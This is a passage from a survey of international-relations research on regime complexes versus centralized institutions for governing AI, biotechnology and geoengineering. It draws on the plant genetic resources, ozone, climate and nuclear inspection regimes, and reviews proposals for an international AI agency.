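# Regime complexes, fragmentation and centralization in governing catastrophic technologies

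## What a regime complex is, and what centralization would mean

A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping international institutions that deal with the same subject, with no agreed hierarchy among them. Biotechnology, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space) and artificial intelligence each fall under a regime complex. On dangerous pathogens, for example, one treaty bans biological weapons, the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to outbreaks, and national governments write most of the rules for laboratories. Political scientists have debated since the early 2000s whether such arrangements do worse than a single central institution would. Researchers who study global catastrophes have joined the debate because a mistake in any of these fields could harm people everywhere.

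### Regimes

Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defines a regime as the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that states expect one another to follow in one area of international relations. Most later work repeats this definition. "Regime" here does not mean a government. Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right, such as the belief, in world trade, that open markets enrich everyone. Norms are standards of conduct, expressed as rights and obligations, such as the duty to give every member of the trade regime the terms given to the most favoured one. Rules prescribe or forbid specific acts, as a ceiling on a particular tariff does. Procedures are the accepted ways of reaching collective decisions, such as rounds of trade negotiations.

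Krasner gives principles and norms more weight than rules and procedures. States change a regime internally when they alter only its rules or procedures, but they replace or end it when they drop its principles or norms. A regime also has to outlast a temporary bargain. The belligerents in the Korean War refrained from bombing certain sanctuaries, but Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, does not count this restraint as a regime because it rested on short-term calculation and would lapse when the calculation changed.

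In the same volume, Susan Strange argued against the concept. She held that talk of regimes obscures the power and interests that drive states, and that regimes collapse when either shifts. In Krasner's scheme, power and interests shape regimes, which then have some effect of their own on what states do. The same dispute recurs whenever someone proposes a new institution for a dangerous technology.

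### The plant genetic resources case

Most early studies examined regimes one at a time, each built around a treaty and an organization. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) coined the term "regime complex" to describe a subject where this approach did not work. Plant genetic resources are seeds, cuttings, plant extracts and the genes in them, whether raw, like a wild flower with a useful gene, or worked, like a crop variety or drug made from it. Five international institutions had rules on the subject, and none had precedence over the others.

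For centuries plants were treated as the common heritage of mankind. A farmer could own a particular plant, but nobody owned its genes, and states generally let foreigners take small samples. Commercial plant breeders were the first to want a change, and in 1961 the industrialized states where they were concentrated agreed on the International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV, from its French initials). It gave breeders a limited right in the varieties they produced. Competitors could not copy a variety but could breed from it, and raw material stayed open to all. In the 1970s biologists learned to recombine DNA, which raised the potential value of genes. The US Supreme Court held in 1980 that an inventor could patent a genetically engineered bacterium, and American firms began to press for similar protection abroad.

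Developing countries, the source of many of the valuable samples, objected that they gave seeds away and then paid for the varieties bred from them. They took the complaint to the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency open to all states. In 1983 a coalition of mainly Latin American countries secured an International Undertaking there, which was not legally binding. It treated both raw and worked material as common heritage, available without restriction. Eight industrialized countries entered formal reservations. In 1989 the FAO added an "agreed interpretation" vague enough for most of the reluctant countries to join, though not the United States, Canada or Japan.

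By then the developing countries were changing their minds. Forest plants might hold the genes for future medicines, so owning them looked better than sharing them. In 1991 the drug company Merck signed a contract with a Costa Rican institute for the right to search the country's rainforest. The same year, a new annex to the Undertaking made common heritage subject to states' sovereignty over their plants, which reversed the original idea. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity confirmed those sovereign rights and required its parties to fairly share the benefits of using genetic resources.

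Environment ministries had dominated that negotiation. Meanwhile, trade ministers from nearly the same states were finishing the World Trade Organization's (WTO) 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. It requires members to grant patents on microorganisms and to protect plant varieties, either by patent or by a special system of their own. Members can enforce these duties through the WTO's dispute procedure. The FAO and biodiversity texts, in Raustiala and Victor's judgement, had little effect on the flow of genetic material.

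By the mid-1990s, a seed in an international gene bank was common property under the bank's founding principle, state property under the biodiversity convention, and potentially the basis for a private patent under TRIPS. The gene banks tried ignoring the convention. They also tried keeping samples collected before 1992 apart from later ones, but this was nearly unworkable because a modern variety descends from dozens of strains. In 2001 the FAO's members agreed on a new treaty (Raustiala and Victor date it to 2002) that settled the conflict for 35 food and 29 feed crops. Breeders may draw on a common pool, and those who sell products made from it pay a share of the profit into a conservation fund.

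In Krasner's terms this was a change of regime, because ownership had replaced sharing as the norm for nearly everything outside that pool, though no single conference decided on the whole change.

Raustiala and Victor use the history to explore four conjectures about how regime complexes develop. One is that existing rules shape new ones, because negotiators within a regime complex never start from nothing. When the drafters of TRIPS began, UPOV and the Undertaking were already in place. They could not agree on a single form of protection for plant varieties and settled for a loose clause. By contrast, the drafters of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer could write exact limits and dates because no earlier rules covered the chemicals it regulated. Raustiala and Victor also expect governments to take a proposal to whichever body suits them best, a practice called forum shopping.

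Their other conjectures concern contradictions, which accumulate where regimes overlap because different ministries negotiate on different timetables. Diplomats respond with savings clauses, which purport to leave an older treaty intact when a newer one conflicts with it. Sometimes they instead create a contradiction on purpose, to force another body to reopen a question. Because nobody can write precise rules for every contingency across five institutions, states agree on broad language and find out in practice what it means, as the gene banks did.

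The evidence for all this is a single case, which Raustiala and Victor concede is unusually intricate. They also offer a rival explanation, attributing the move from sharing to ownership to the rising value of genes. Here they follow the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued that property rights appear when a resource becomes valuable enough to justify them. A single institution might well have arrived at ownership too. The overlap between institutions seems to explain the detours and vague clauses along the way better than it explains the outcome.

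### Hierarchy and conflict in the later definitions

The original definition had two main conditions, that the institutions partly overlap and that no hierarchy orders them. In 2013 Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young proposed a different definition, which Orsini restates in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance* (2023). It requires at least three regimes on a common subject, with overlapping members, whose interactions people recognize as potentially problematic. They dropped the condition about hierarchy, which they considered ambiguous and unnecessary. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala 2018) restores that condition and drops most of the others. Under its definition, two institutions are enough, and they need not have clashed, as long as both can claim authority over the same matter.

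If one of three bodies had acknowledged power to overrule the other two, they could form a regime complex under the 2013 definition but not under Alter and Raustiala's 2018 definition. Only the 2018 definition would include two treaties that overlap on paper but have never conflicted. Alter and Raustiala argue that rules overlap inside countries too, but there a court, a legislature or an election can settle which one prevails. Internationally, claims to supremacy are themselves disputed. Article 103 of the UN Charter puts the Charter above other treaties, lawyers hold that certain basic principles override all other rules, and the European Union's Court of Justice has put EU law and human rights first.

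The 2018 definition is more useful for comparing regime complexes with central institutions, because much of what a central institution would add is an agreed way of deciding which rule applies when two conflict. The 2013 definition is useful for picking out overlaps that somebody has found troublesome, since a long list of bodies with an interest in AI or biotechnology does not by itself show a problem.

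Other scholars avoid the word "complex" because it suggests a structure where there may be none. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) instead uses "fragmentation" to describe a patchwork of institutions in one field that differ in kind, membership, geographical reach and subject matter. The paper uses the word neutrally and treats fragmentation as a matter of degree, since every field has some. It sorts cases by how the institutions relate to one another.

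| Type of fragmentation | Institutions | Core norms | Main actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | Integrated | All support the same institutions |
| Cooperative | Core institutions, with the others loosely tied to them | Not in conflict | Some stay outside but cooperate |
| Conflictive | Largely unrelated | In conflict | Support different institutions |

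Ozone is their example of synergy. The Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol cover the whole subject, and although not every state has ratified every later amendment, all the amendments belong to the same framework. Climate governance in 2009 was mainly cooperative. Almost every state belonged to the UN climate convention, but the United States had stayed out of its Kyoto Protocol, and many smaller partnerships had formed, a few of which conflicted with the UN process. Governance of plant genetic resources is conflictive because supporters of the biodiversity convention and of TRIPS went on to sign regional and bilateral agreements that strengthened one side against the other.

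A field can move from one type to another, and its label also depends on what one includes in the subject. The ozone regime looks exemplary if one considers only ozone, but less so if one includes climate. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and that states took decades to agree on an amendment dealing with them.

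### Centralization as a scale

Cihon and colleagues define centralization as the degree to which the coordination, oversight or regulation of a subject lies with a single global institution. Trade is highly centralized because the WTO applies common norms to all its members and rules on their disputes, though many states also trade under preferential agreements among smaller groups. Environmental governance is much less centralized. Biermann and colleagues report more than 700 multilateral environmental agreements in force, and the UN Environment Programme cannot require the bodies that run them to defer to it when they overlap.

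Disease control falls somewhere in between. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives the WHO a central role in it, but also notes that the WHO could do little about the civil war in Sudan, where a pause in the fighting may have been necessary to eradicate smallpox. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) places AI near the environmental end, because no institution had become its core regulator.

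Central bodies at the same point on this scale can have different powers. A body may only coordinate, by convening governments, gathering information and discouraging duplicated work. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, for example, hosts discussion but has no mandate to negotiate agreements. A stronger body sets rules that bind its members, as the WTO does on patents. An even stronger body checks whether states comply and penalizes those that do not.

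Even these last two powers can be held by different actors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but the UN Security Council decides on sanctions. The WTO rules on complaints, but the usual penalty is a trade restriction that the injured state imposes itself. The economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume, observes that this kind of enforcement can increase the protectionism it is supposed to curb. He sees little way around this because, with no world government, an international arrangement has to be self-enforcing, so that its members find it in their own interest to comply. A proposal to centralize the governance of AI or biotechnology therefore means little until its supporters specify which powers would move and who would bear the burden of using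 them.

### Why catastrophic technologies raise the stakes

A catastrophic technology is one whose misuse, accident or unilateral use could do serious harm on a global scale. Protection against such harm is a global public good: every country benefits, including those that contribute nothing. Barrett, in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary for the magazine Resources, sorts such goods by whose effort counts. If g₁ to gₙ stand for the efforts of n countries, each between 0 and 1, the level of protection is one of the following:

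- total effort: g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- single best effort: the largest of the g's
- weakest link: the smallest of the g's

Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, and each is tempted to leave the work to others. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one country's best effort, and Barrett expects some country to make it for its own sake. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, the country that did the least to stop the disease. The last endemic case occurred in 1977 in Somalia, which then had a government able to help with isolation and vaccination. After 1991 it had none, and Barrett doubted that the world could repeat the eradication. If nine out of ten countries do everything asked of them and the tenth does nothing, the climate effort reaches nine tenths of its maximum, the asteroid is deflected, and smallpox survives.

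Much of the danger from biotechnology has the weakest-link form, because a pathogen that escapes from the most careless laboratory can spread to countries whose own laboratories are safe. The fit is not exact, because safer laboratories also add some risk. Suppose that 99 laboratories each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of a disastrous leak and that one more has a chance of one in 100. The careless laboratory then accounts for about nine tenths of the total risk. If the other 99 all halved their risk, the total would fall by less than a twentieth. An agreement that only careful states join would therefore reduce the danger only slightly.

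Geoengineering reverses the asteroid case, since one state might be able to act alone and impose a result that others do not want (the free-driver problem). AI can be a weakest-link problem if one reckless developer can endanger everyone, though the number of developers able to do so matters a great deal. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) also treats mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do, as a separate problem. Much of the governance of all three technologies consists of such agreements.

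The regime complex for plant genetic resources took almost two decades to get from the Undertaking to the 2001 treaty, as states agreed on vague wording and worked out the details in practice. The delay caused confusion, some bad feeling and perhaps slower plant breeding. Trial and error is a much worse way to learn when a single error could kill millions, and this counts against a loose patchwork of institutions. It also counts against relying entirely on one institution, which might be set up late, be badly designed, or not include the state with the weakest controls.

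Writers on this problem take four positions. Centralizers hold that only a single institution with authority over the whole subject can close the gaps that might allow a catastrophe. Defenders of overlapping institutions answer that many bodies can start sooner, try different methods and cover for one another's failures. Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body could do better or worse than a patchwork, depending on how well it is designed. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, considers power before structure, asking which states and companies can create and enforce any arrangement and what reason they have to do so.

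## The case for one central institution

Supporters of a central institution argue that concentrated authority changes what states do, that one body costs less and so lets poor states and civil society take part, and that one mandate prevents contradictory rules. They also argue that a dangerous technology needs one inspector that everyone accepts, because a single gap can defeat the whole effort. Most of the evidence on authority, cost and consistency comes from trade and the environment, while the claim about inspection relies on experience from the nuclear age.

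### Authority

A regime's power lies in rules, norms and expert knowledge that no single state controls. Cihon and colleagues argue that this power is more effective when one institution holds it than when many share it, both in dealing with member states and in competing with other organizations. Their main example is the WTO, whose power to rule on disputes gives officials a reason to check new measures against its rules before adopting them.

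This caution has spread beyond trade. Cihon and colleagues cite *The Big Chill*, a 2004 article by the political scientist Robyn Eckersley, which describes a "chilling" effect on environmental treaties. After the WTO opened in 1995, negotiators of these treaties began to avoid trade measures, and even to avoid discussing them, for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. The WTO did not have to rule against any treaty for this to happen. Trade restrictions are among the few ways such treaties can put pressure on states that have not joined. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, gave states a reason to join by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with those that had not.

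The chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists of clauses that nobody proposed, and some negotiators might have avoided trade measures anyway. It also did not block every trade measure. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 allows countries to refuse imports of genetically modified organisms, though its drafters felt they needed a preamble that preserves states' duties under other agreements while denying that the protocol ranks below them. Still, if Eckersley is right, a central body altered treaties that it had no part in writing. This is awkward for advocates of centralization because the changes came at the expense of environmental policy. A powerful agency for AI or biotechnology would probably also affect neighbouring policy areas, and its founders could not count on the effect being good.

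Cihon and colleagues give another reason to centralize authority over a new technology. Research on the design of international institutions has associated uncertainty, about both the technology and what states want from it, with somewhat more centralized regimes. This association shows what states tend to choose when they are unsure, but it is weaker evidence that they choose well. A standing body can study a risk as it develops, and if it also has authority, it can turn its forecasters' warnings into rules without new negotiations among several organizations.

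### Cost and participation

States often centralize to save money. One secretariat can do work that several would otherwise duplicate, and each government attends one set of meetings and writes one set of reports. Environmental lawyers use the term "treaty congestion" for the opposite condition, in which hundreds of agreements, some overlapping, each have their own meetings, monitoring and paperwork. Cihon and colleagues note that congestion burdens rich and poor countries alike, but poor countries have fewer resources to handle it.

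Suppose ten bodies deal with a subject and each meets twice a year. A government with fifty officials on the subject can send a prepared delegation to all twenty meetings, but a government with three has to skip most of them and may not know in advance which will matter. If a single body held two longer meetings, the three officials could attend both. Charities and campaign groups have the same problem, and Cihon and colleagues warn that a fractured regime could shut many of them out. In AI, they already saw overlapping meetings around the world and several organizations each needing to hire machine-learning specialists, who are scarce and expensive.

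The reasoning is plausible, but it rests on examples, with no estimate of how much a merger would save or how many absent delegations would return. A small state can also attend every meeting and still have little influence, as at the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on financial contributions. If a central body has binding powers and weighted votes, a poor country might spend less to attend but suffer more when outvoted.

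### Contradictory rules

The best-known contradiction between environmental regimes concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which states promoted under one treaty and tried to restrain under another. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged HFCs as replacements for chlorofluorocarbons, coolants and propellants whose chlorine destroys ozone. But many HFCs trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide, and in 1997 the Kyoto Protocol put them on the list of gases that industrialized countries had to limit.

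The parties to the Montreal Protocol resolved the conflict by adopting the Kigali Amendment in 2016 (Cihon and colleagues give the year as 2015). It phases HFCs down over decades, and some countries do not have to freeze their consumption until 2028. Cihon and colleagues attribute the episode, along with turf wars and wasted effort, to the lack of a central authority over environmental agreements. A body responsible for both ozone and climate would have had to deal with the conflict internally.

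A joint authority might have made the same decision in 1987. Chlorofluorocarbons are themselves powerful greenhouse gases, so replacing them quickly helped the climate as well as the ozone layer, and HFCs were available. A joint authority could more plausibly have prepared sooner for the next replacement. The ozone regime was also about as centralized as environmental regimes get, yet the problem still arose at the edge of its mandate. A wider mandate would cover more issues but would still have limits.

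Deciding how much a central institution should cover is especially hard for AI. One objection to any central AI body is that "AI" is a loose name for many technologies with different risks, which no single regulator could sensibly cover. Cihon and colleagues find this important but not entirely convincing, since most countries have an energy or environment ministry even though those subjects have equally vague limits. A central body could also take on only part of the field, such as the most dangerous military uses or the computing hardware that large systems depend on. Hardware is a good candidate because rules on computing power affect nearly every use of AI, so separate bodies regulating it for separate purposes would constantly interfere with one another.

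### The world environment organization

Around 2000, scholars argued over whether to apply this reasoning to environmental governance as a whole. Frank Biermann, later the lead author of the 2009 paper on fragmentation, proposed turning the UN Environment Programme, a modest body that depended on voluntary contributions, into a world environment organization with a secure budget and the standing of a full agency to coordinate the many treaties. Daniel Esty and Maria Ivanova made a related case in 2002, and Cihon and colleagues take much of their argument about cost and duplication from it. Esty and Ivanova were warier of a large bureaucracy and favoured a light structure built around the functions a global body would have to perform, such as gathering data and giving governments a place to bargain.

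Calestous Juma, who had run the secretariat of the biodiversity convention, replied to advocates of centralization in 2000. According to Cihon and colleagues, he objected that reorganization would use up scarce political attention, cost a great deal to negotiate, and move discussion away from experienced bodies. Diplomats would spend years on seats, budgets and headquarters while the pollution continued, and the new staff would then have to relearn what the old secretariats knew.

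Biermann and Juma could agree that the treaties overlapped and still disagree about whether the overlap held environmental policy back. If governments did not want to pay for stricter protection, a new agency would have faced the same reluctance. Governments never created such an agency. In 2012 they opened the governing body of the UN Environment Programme to every UN member but left the treaty secretariats where they were, so neither side's prediction has been tested.

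Juma's objection is stronger for some subjects than for others, because the drawbacks of centralizing depend on which institutions already exist. A new biotechnology agency would have to take over work from the WHO and other bodies with decades of practice. In AI, far fewer organizations have much experience that could be lost.

### A single inspector

Inspection matters most where safety depends on the least careful actor. Governments are unlikely to accept burdensome limits unless they can find out whether their rivals are keeping to them too. Companies' promises will not settle that, so inspectors have to check, and governments have to believe their reports.

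Dividing inspection among several institutions can open gaps even when every inspector is competent. Suppose a treaty requires inspection of any AI project whose computing power exceeds a set limit. A company splits its project between data centres in two countries, using 60 per cent of the limit in each. Two inspectorates with separate records would each see a project below the limit, whereas one with access to both sites would see a project 20 per cent over it. Divided authority also gives developers a reason to move to the country with the more lenient inspector. When two inspectors disagree, each government can cite the finding it prefers.

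The weakest-link argument is a reason not to split up coverage, but it doesn't rule out a second inspector who checks the same sites. Duplication may even help. If each of two inspectorates misses one violation in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Nuclear inspection is partly duplicated in this way. Euratom, the European nuclear body, and a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil run their own inspections alongside those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which remains the one that reports to the world as a whole. The argument therefore supports bringing all the information together in one place and having a single verdict that states accept. It gives much less support to putting research, standards and emergency response in the same institution.

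### What a central AI body would do

Proposals for an international AI body differ greatly in how much power it would have. Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals in *International AI Institutions* and sorted them into seven models by the body's function. The examples in the table are existing institutions in other fields with a comparable role.

| Model | What the body could do | Comparable institution |
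|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Assess evidence and publish it, without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Political consensus and norms | Bring governments together to agree on informal standards | G7 |
| Coordination of policy | Align national rules and technical standards | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement | Check compliance with standards or restrictions and act on breaches | IAEA |
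| Stabilization and emergency response | Watch for crises and coordinate the response | WHO, in disease outbreaks |
| Joint research | Run a shared laboratory or programme | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits | Give more countries access to the technology or its products | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

Only the enforcement model would give an agency power over uncooperative developers. The scientific model requires the least from states and attracted early support. In 2018, France and Canada proposed an AI panel similar to the IPCC, which led to a looser body, the Global Partnership on AI. In 2023, Geoff Mulgan and others suggested a Global AI Observatory that would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important systems, help governments draft laws, and report each year on the state of AI. The observatory could give governments a good deal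 of information about a dangerous system, but it would have no power to stop anyone from running it.

Maas and Villalobos collect critics' objections to even this modest kind of body. Governments founded the IPCC after almost two decades of international scientific assessments, and researchers agree less about some risks from AI than climate scientists did about the risks of climate change. Researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission. The lack of data is an argument for a more powerful body, since one that cannot demand information may have little to assess.

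In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than people. Any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and test whether systems met safety standards. It could also limit how widely developers deployed them and dictate how securely they kept them. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and individual countries would still decide matters such as what an AI may say. The founders thought that companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme, and that individual countries could then put it into practice, before any agency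 existed.

This is the fullest list of powers in any of the prominent calls. It comes from people whose company the agency would have inspected, so they have relevant knowledge but also an interest in where the threshold falls. They did not say who would appoint the inspectors or what would happen to a state that refused to admit them.

The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Mary Robinson, once president of Ireland, also took the IAEA as a model in May 2023. They wanted the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, draft a treaty establishing an AI safety agency. The new arrangements would put powerful AI under safety protocols, keep its use within international law and share its benefits with poorer countries. Robinson repeated the call after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies and governments had made only voluntary commitments.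 In its current programme, *Artificial Intelligence*, the group asks governments to work towards a "global norm-setting body". Such a body, which is the second row of the table, could operate without inspectors.

In September 2026 Robinson returned to the subject with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a treaty body with its own inspectors. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. The institutions that govern those earlier risks have very different powers. The IAEA can send inspectors, while the WHO mostly depends on governments to report outbreaks and follow its advice.

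The same week, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat and one of eight candidates for UN Secretary-General, called for states to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published by Lrytas as *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she said she wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on the technology's future. She did not propose an agency, and she acknowledged that paralysis in the UN Security Council was a problem. In November, António Guterres, the outgoing Secretary-General, asked states to begin talks on a framework for AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). By the end of 2026, prominent people supported treating AI like nuclear weapons but had not agreed on what powers an agency should have.

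### The nuclear comparison

Many researchers think the nuclear comparison is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the common objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect. Private companies do much of the development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

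Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close likeness. Researchers can draw on it for concepts to describe rivalry between states, learn which approaches will not work, and use it to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which illustrates the last two uses, would have given an international authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. Governments seriously considered the plan, which makes a strong AI agency look less fanciful. But the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, expect the same response to any AI scheme that locks in one country's lead.

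Hatz defends the study of nuclear history, and someone could accept that defense and still think an IAEA for AI is a bad idea. Centralizers also need to argue that they are comparing the jobs of the two agencies, so the technologies can differ. Nuclear inspectors receive a state's declaration of its material, measure what is there, and report any mismatch. Inspectors would need something to count to do the same job for AI. Several proposals in Hatz's review suggest advanced computer chips, whose supply chain has a few points that governments can control. OpenAI's founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use could make their scheme workable.

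On this reply, the differences matter where they get in the way of the institution's job. One obstacle is that AI has many uses, and the same chips can run a weather forecast or train a dangerous system. Inspectors would have to do more than count chips, so they would also need to examine what developers build, as OpenAI's founders proposed. Copying is a harder problem, because a thief can copy a trained AI system and leave the original in place, whereas stolen enriched uranium leaves a gap in the accounts. Chip counts might therefore reveal the training of a very large system but miss the copies that spread afterwards.

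Maas and Villalobos warn that people who model an AI agency on organizations founded decades ago may underestimate how much world politics has changed since. Governments now tend to stretch existing rules or adapt existing institutions before they create new ones, and the United States has moved away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements.

The inspection scheme also depends on having few developers to inspect. In the same 2023 text, OpenAI's founders argued that stopping superintelligence would be very hard because it got cheaper to build every year and the number of developers was growing rapidly. With these trends, the agency would have more and more sites to inspect if it left the threshold unchanged. If it raised the threshold to keep the number manageable, systems that once required inspection would no longer get it.

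## The case for overlapping institutions

Defenders of overlapping institutions compare them with the central bodies governments are willing to create, which may be much weaker than the ones centralizers have in mind. Most of their evidence comes from climate change, where governments spent two decades on a comprehensive treaty system and ended up with a looser arrangement. Defenders have since applied the argument to AI and added that several institutions can back one another up.

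### The climate regime complex

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), Robert Keohane and Victor, co-author of the study of plant genetic resources, applied the idea of a regime complex to everything governments were doing about the climate, inside and outside the UN talks. They called the Kyoto Protocol's practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic" because it did not bind the United States or limit developing countries' emissions.

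A good deal of the effort to limit climate change took place outside the UN climate treaties. In 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to reduce fossil-fuel subsidies. The World Bank was organizing a fund to slow deforestation while UN negotiations on the subject stalled. An agreement that gave India access to foreign nuclear fuel and technology was expected to keep its emissions well below forecasts. Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol had done much more than Kyoto to reduce warming gases. Nobody directed all these efforts, but some were connected. For example, experience with an early World Bank carbon fund helped negotiators write Kyoto's rules on carbon credits.

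Keohane and Victor expect a single regime when nearly all the most powerful states want similar things across a whole subject. Trade met that condition for decades, because each member gained from access to the others' markets and the most-favoured-nation norm spread the gains. On climate, the European Union wanted binding targets and built its own policies around them, while most developing countries would not limit emissions unless they were paid to. Once European governments invested in their system, they had little reason to reopen it, so countries that disliked it built others alongside it. Governments were also unsure how warming would affect them and what measures they could carry out at home, which made one detailed set of rules hard to accept.

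Trade negotiators can exchange a concession on steel for one on wheat. Such linkages are harder to make on climate, as Keohane (2010) noted in a lecture also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. Limiting emissions, compensating poor countries, adapting to warming and developing new technology are different problems with different supporters, and nobody could arrange all the connections between them in advance. But leading states want some connections. For example, a government that wants deep cuts abroad may need a carbon market to raise the money for them. This demand keeps the separate regimes loosely connected.

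A loose set of institutions can have different rules for different issues and different groups of member states. For example, nobody knew how best to measure and enforce projects that store carbon in forests, so Keohane and Victor preferred several schemes with different rules, which would produce more information than a single scheme agreed in advance. The parts of a regime complex can also change at different speeds, just as some members of the European Union integrated faster than others.

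A single regime is harder to repair. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, industrialized countries could take credit for emission cuts they paid for in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the credits did not represent real cuts, yet many governments pressed for more credits rather than better ones. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the countries with binding limits so that it could trade emissions, but the procedures kept it out. For years the UN climate convention had no formal voting rules, because adopting them required unanimity and oil exporters refused.

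These examples show the faults of one central regime better than they show the merits of a patchwork. Keohane told his audience that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better and that the task was to "make the best of a bad situation". In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a January 2010 Belfer Center summary of the argument, he and Victor allowed that the UN convention could still become a comprehensive regime if the main states came to want the same policies. In the published paper, Keohane and Victor (2011) saw little reason to expect that the emerging regime complex would cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

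Climate change also suits their argument in a way that other subjects may not. Limiting it depends on countries' total effort, so an agreement among only some of them is still worth having. In a weakest-link problem, where the outcome depends on the country that does the least, such an agreement may achieve almost nothing.

### Six criteria for a regime complex

Some regime complexes are much worse than others. Dispersed institutions can contradict one another, give more states a chance to block progress, and leave investors unsure which rules will last. The climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008, which Kyoto's institutions dominated, did badly on all six of the criteria Keohane and Victor use to judge a regime complex.

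| Criterion | What it requires | Weakness in the Kyoto period |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | Some economic competitors had no binding limits, so others had less reason to accept them |
| Accountability | States, campaign groups and the public can hold the parts to a standard and penalize failure | Many states had no limits to answer for |
| Effectiveness | The rules are suitable and members mostly comply | No credible way to secure compliance |
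| Determinacy | Members can readily tell what the rules demand | No mandatory procedure for settling disputes |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock would destroy or transform the arrangement | American dissatisfaction threatened it |
| Epistemic quality | The rules fit scientific knowledge, managers are accountable, and members can revise both | Changing the rules was difficult and highly political |

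The criteria are in tension with the advantages that Keohane and Victor claim for regime complexes. A company planning a power station that will run for forty years wants clear rules that are hard to change, and a regime that adapts easily offers less clarity and stability. The criteria are not weighted, so two analysts could apply them to the same institutions and reach opposite conclusions. They do at least rule out treating a large number of active bodies as an achievement in itself.

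### Experiment, trust and pluralism

Polycentric governance is governance by many decision-making centres that are formally independent but take account of one another. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, made a more positive case for it than Keohane and Victor make for regime complexes. In the 1970s, reformers in the United States wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found that the small and medium-sized ones generally did as well or better at patrolling and answering calls. But crime laboratories worked better when they served a larger area, so the best size depended on the task.

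Ostrom went on to study fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had set their own limits. People who deal with one another regularly can see who takes too much, penalize small breaches early, and change a rule that is not working. They come to trust one another by seeing promises kept. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Ostrom applied this to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries did not have to wait for a global treaty because many emission cuts also bring local benefits such as cleaner air. They could try different policies and learn from one another's results, provided somebody measured them. She warned that polluters might move to places with weaker rules and that some participants would cheat.

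Lessons from a fishing village are hard to apply to rival states. Villagers can see one another's nets, but a government may be unable to see inside a foreign weapons laboratory or AI company. Keohane and Victor conclude more narrowly that a few states can police one another when each can observe the others and retaliate. The few countries in the North Pacific fur seal treaty managed this and could keep others out. Ostrom's kind of trust seems most likely to develop in groups like that one, and least likely among many governments that hide what they are doing.

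Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, defends pluralism on other grounds, arguing in a 2016 article that fragmentation may be both inevitable and creative. The United States and its allies designed the main postwar institutions and kept the most influence in them. Rising powers, regional organizations and campaign groups now want a part in making the rules, and newer bodies give them one. Faude and Grobe Kreul (2020), in *Let's Justify*, add that overlapping institutions can gain legitimacy by having to justify themselves to one another, which a sole authority would not have to do. Both arguments concern who has a say, and giving everyone a say does not guarantee that an institution will be good at preventing disasters.

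### Proposals for AI

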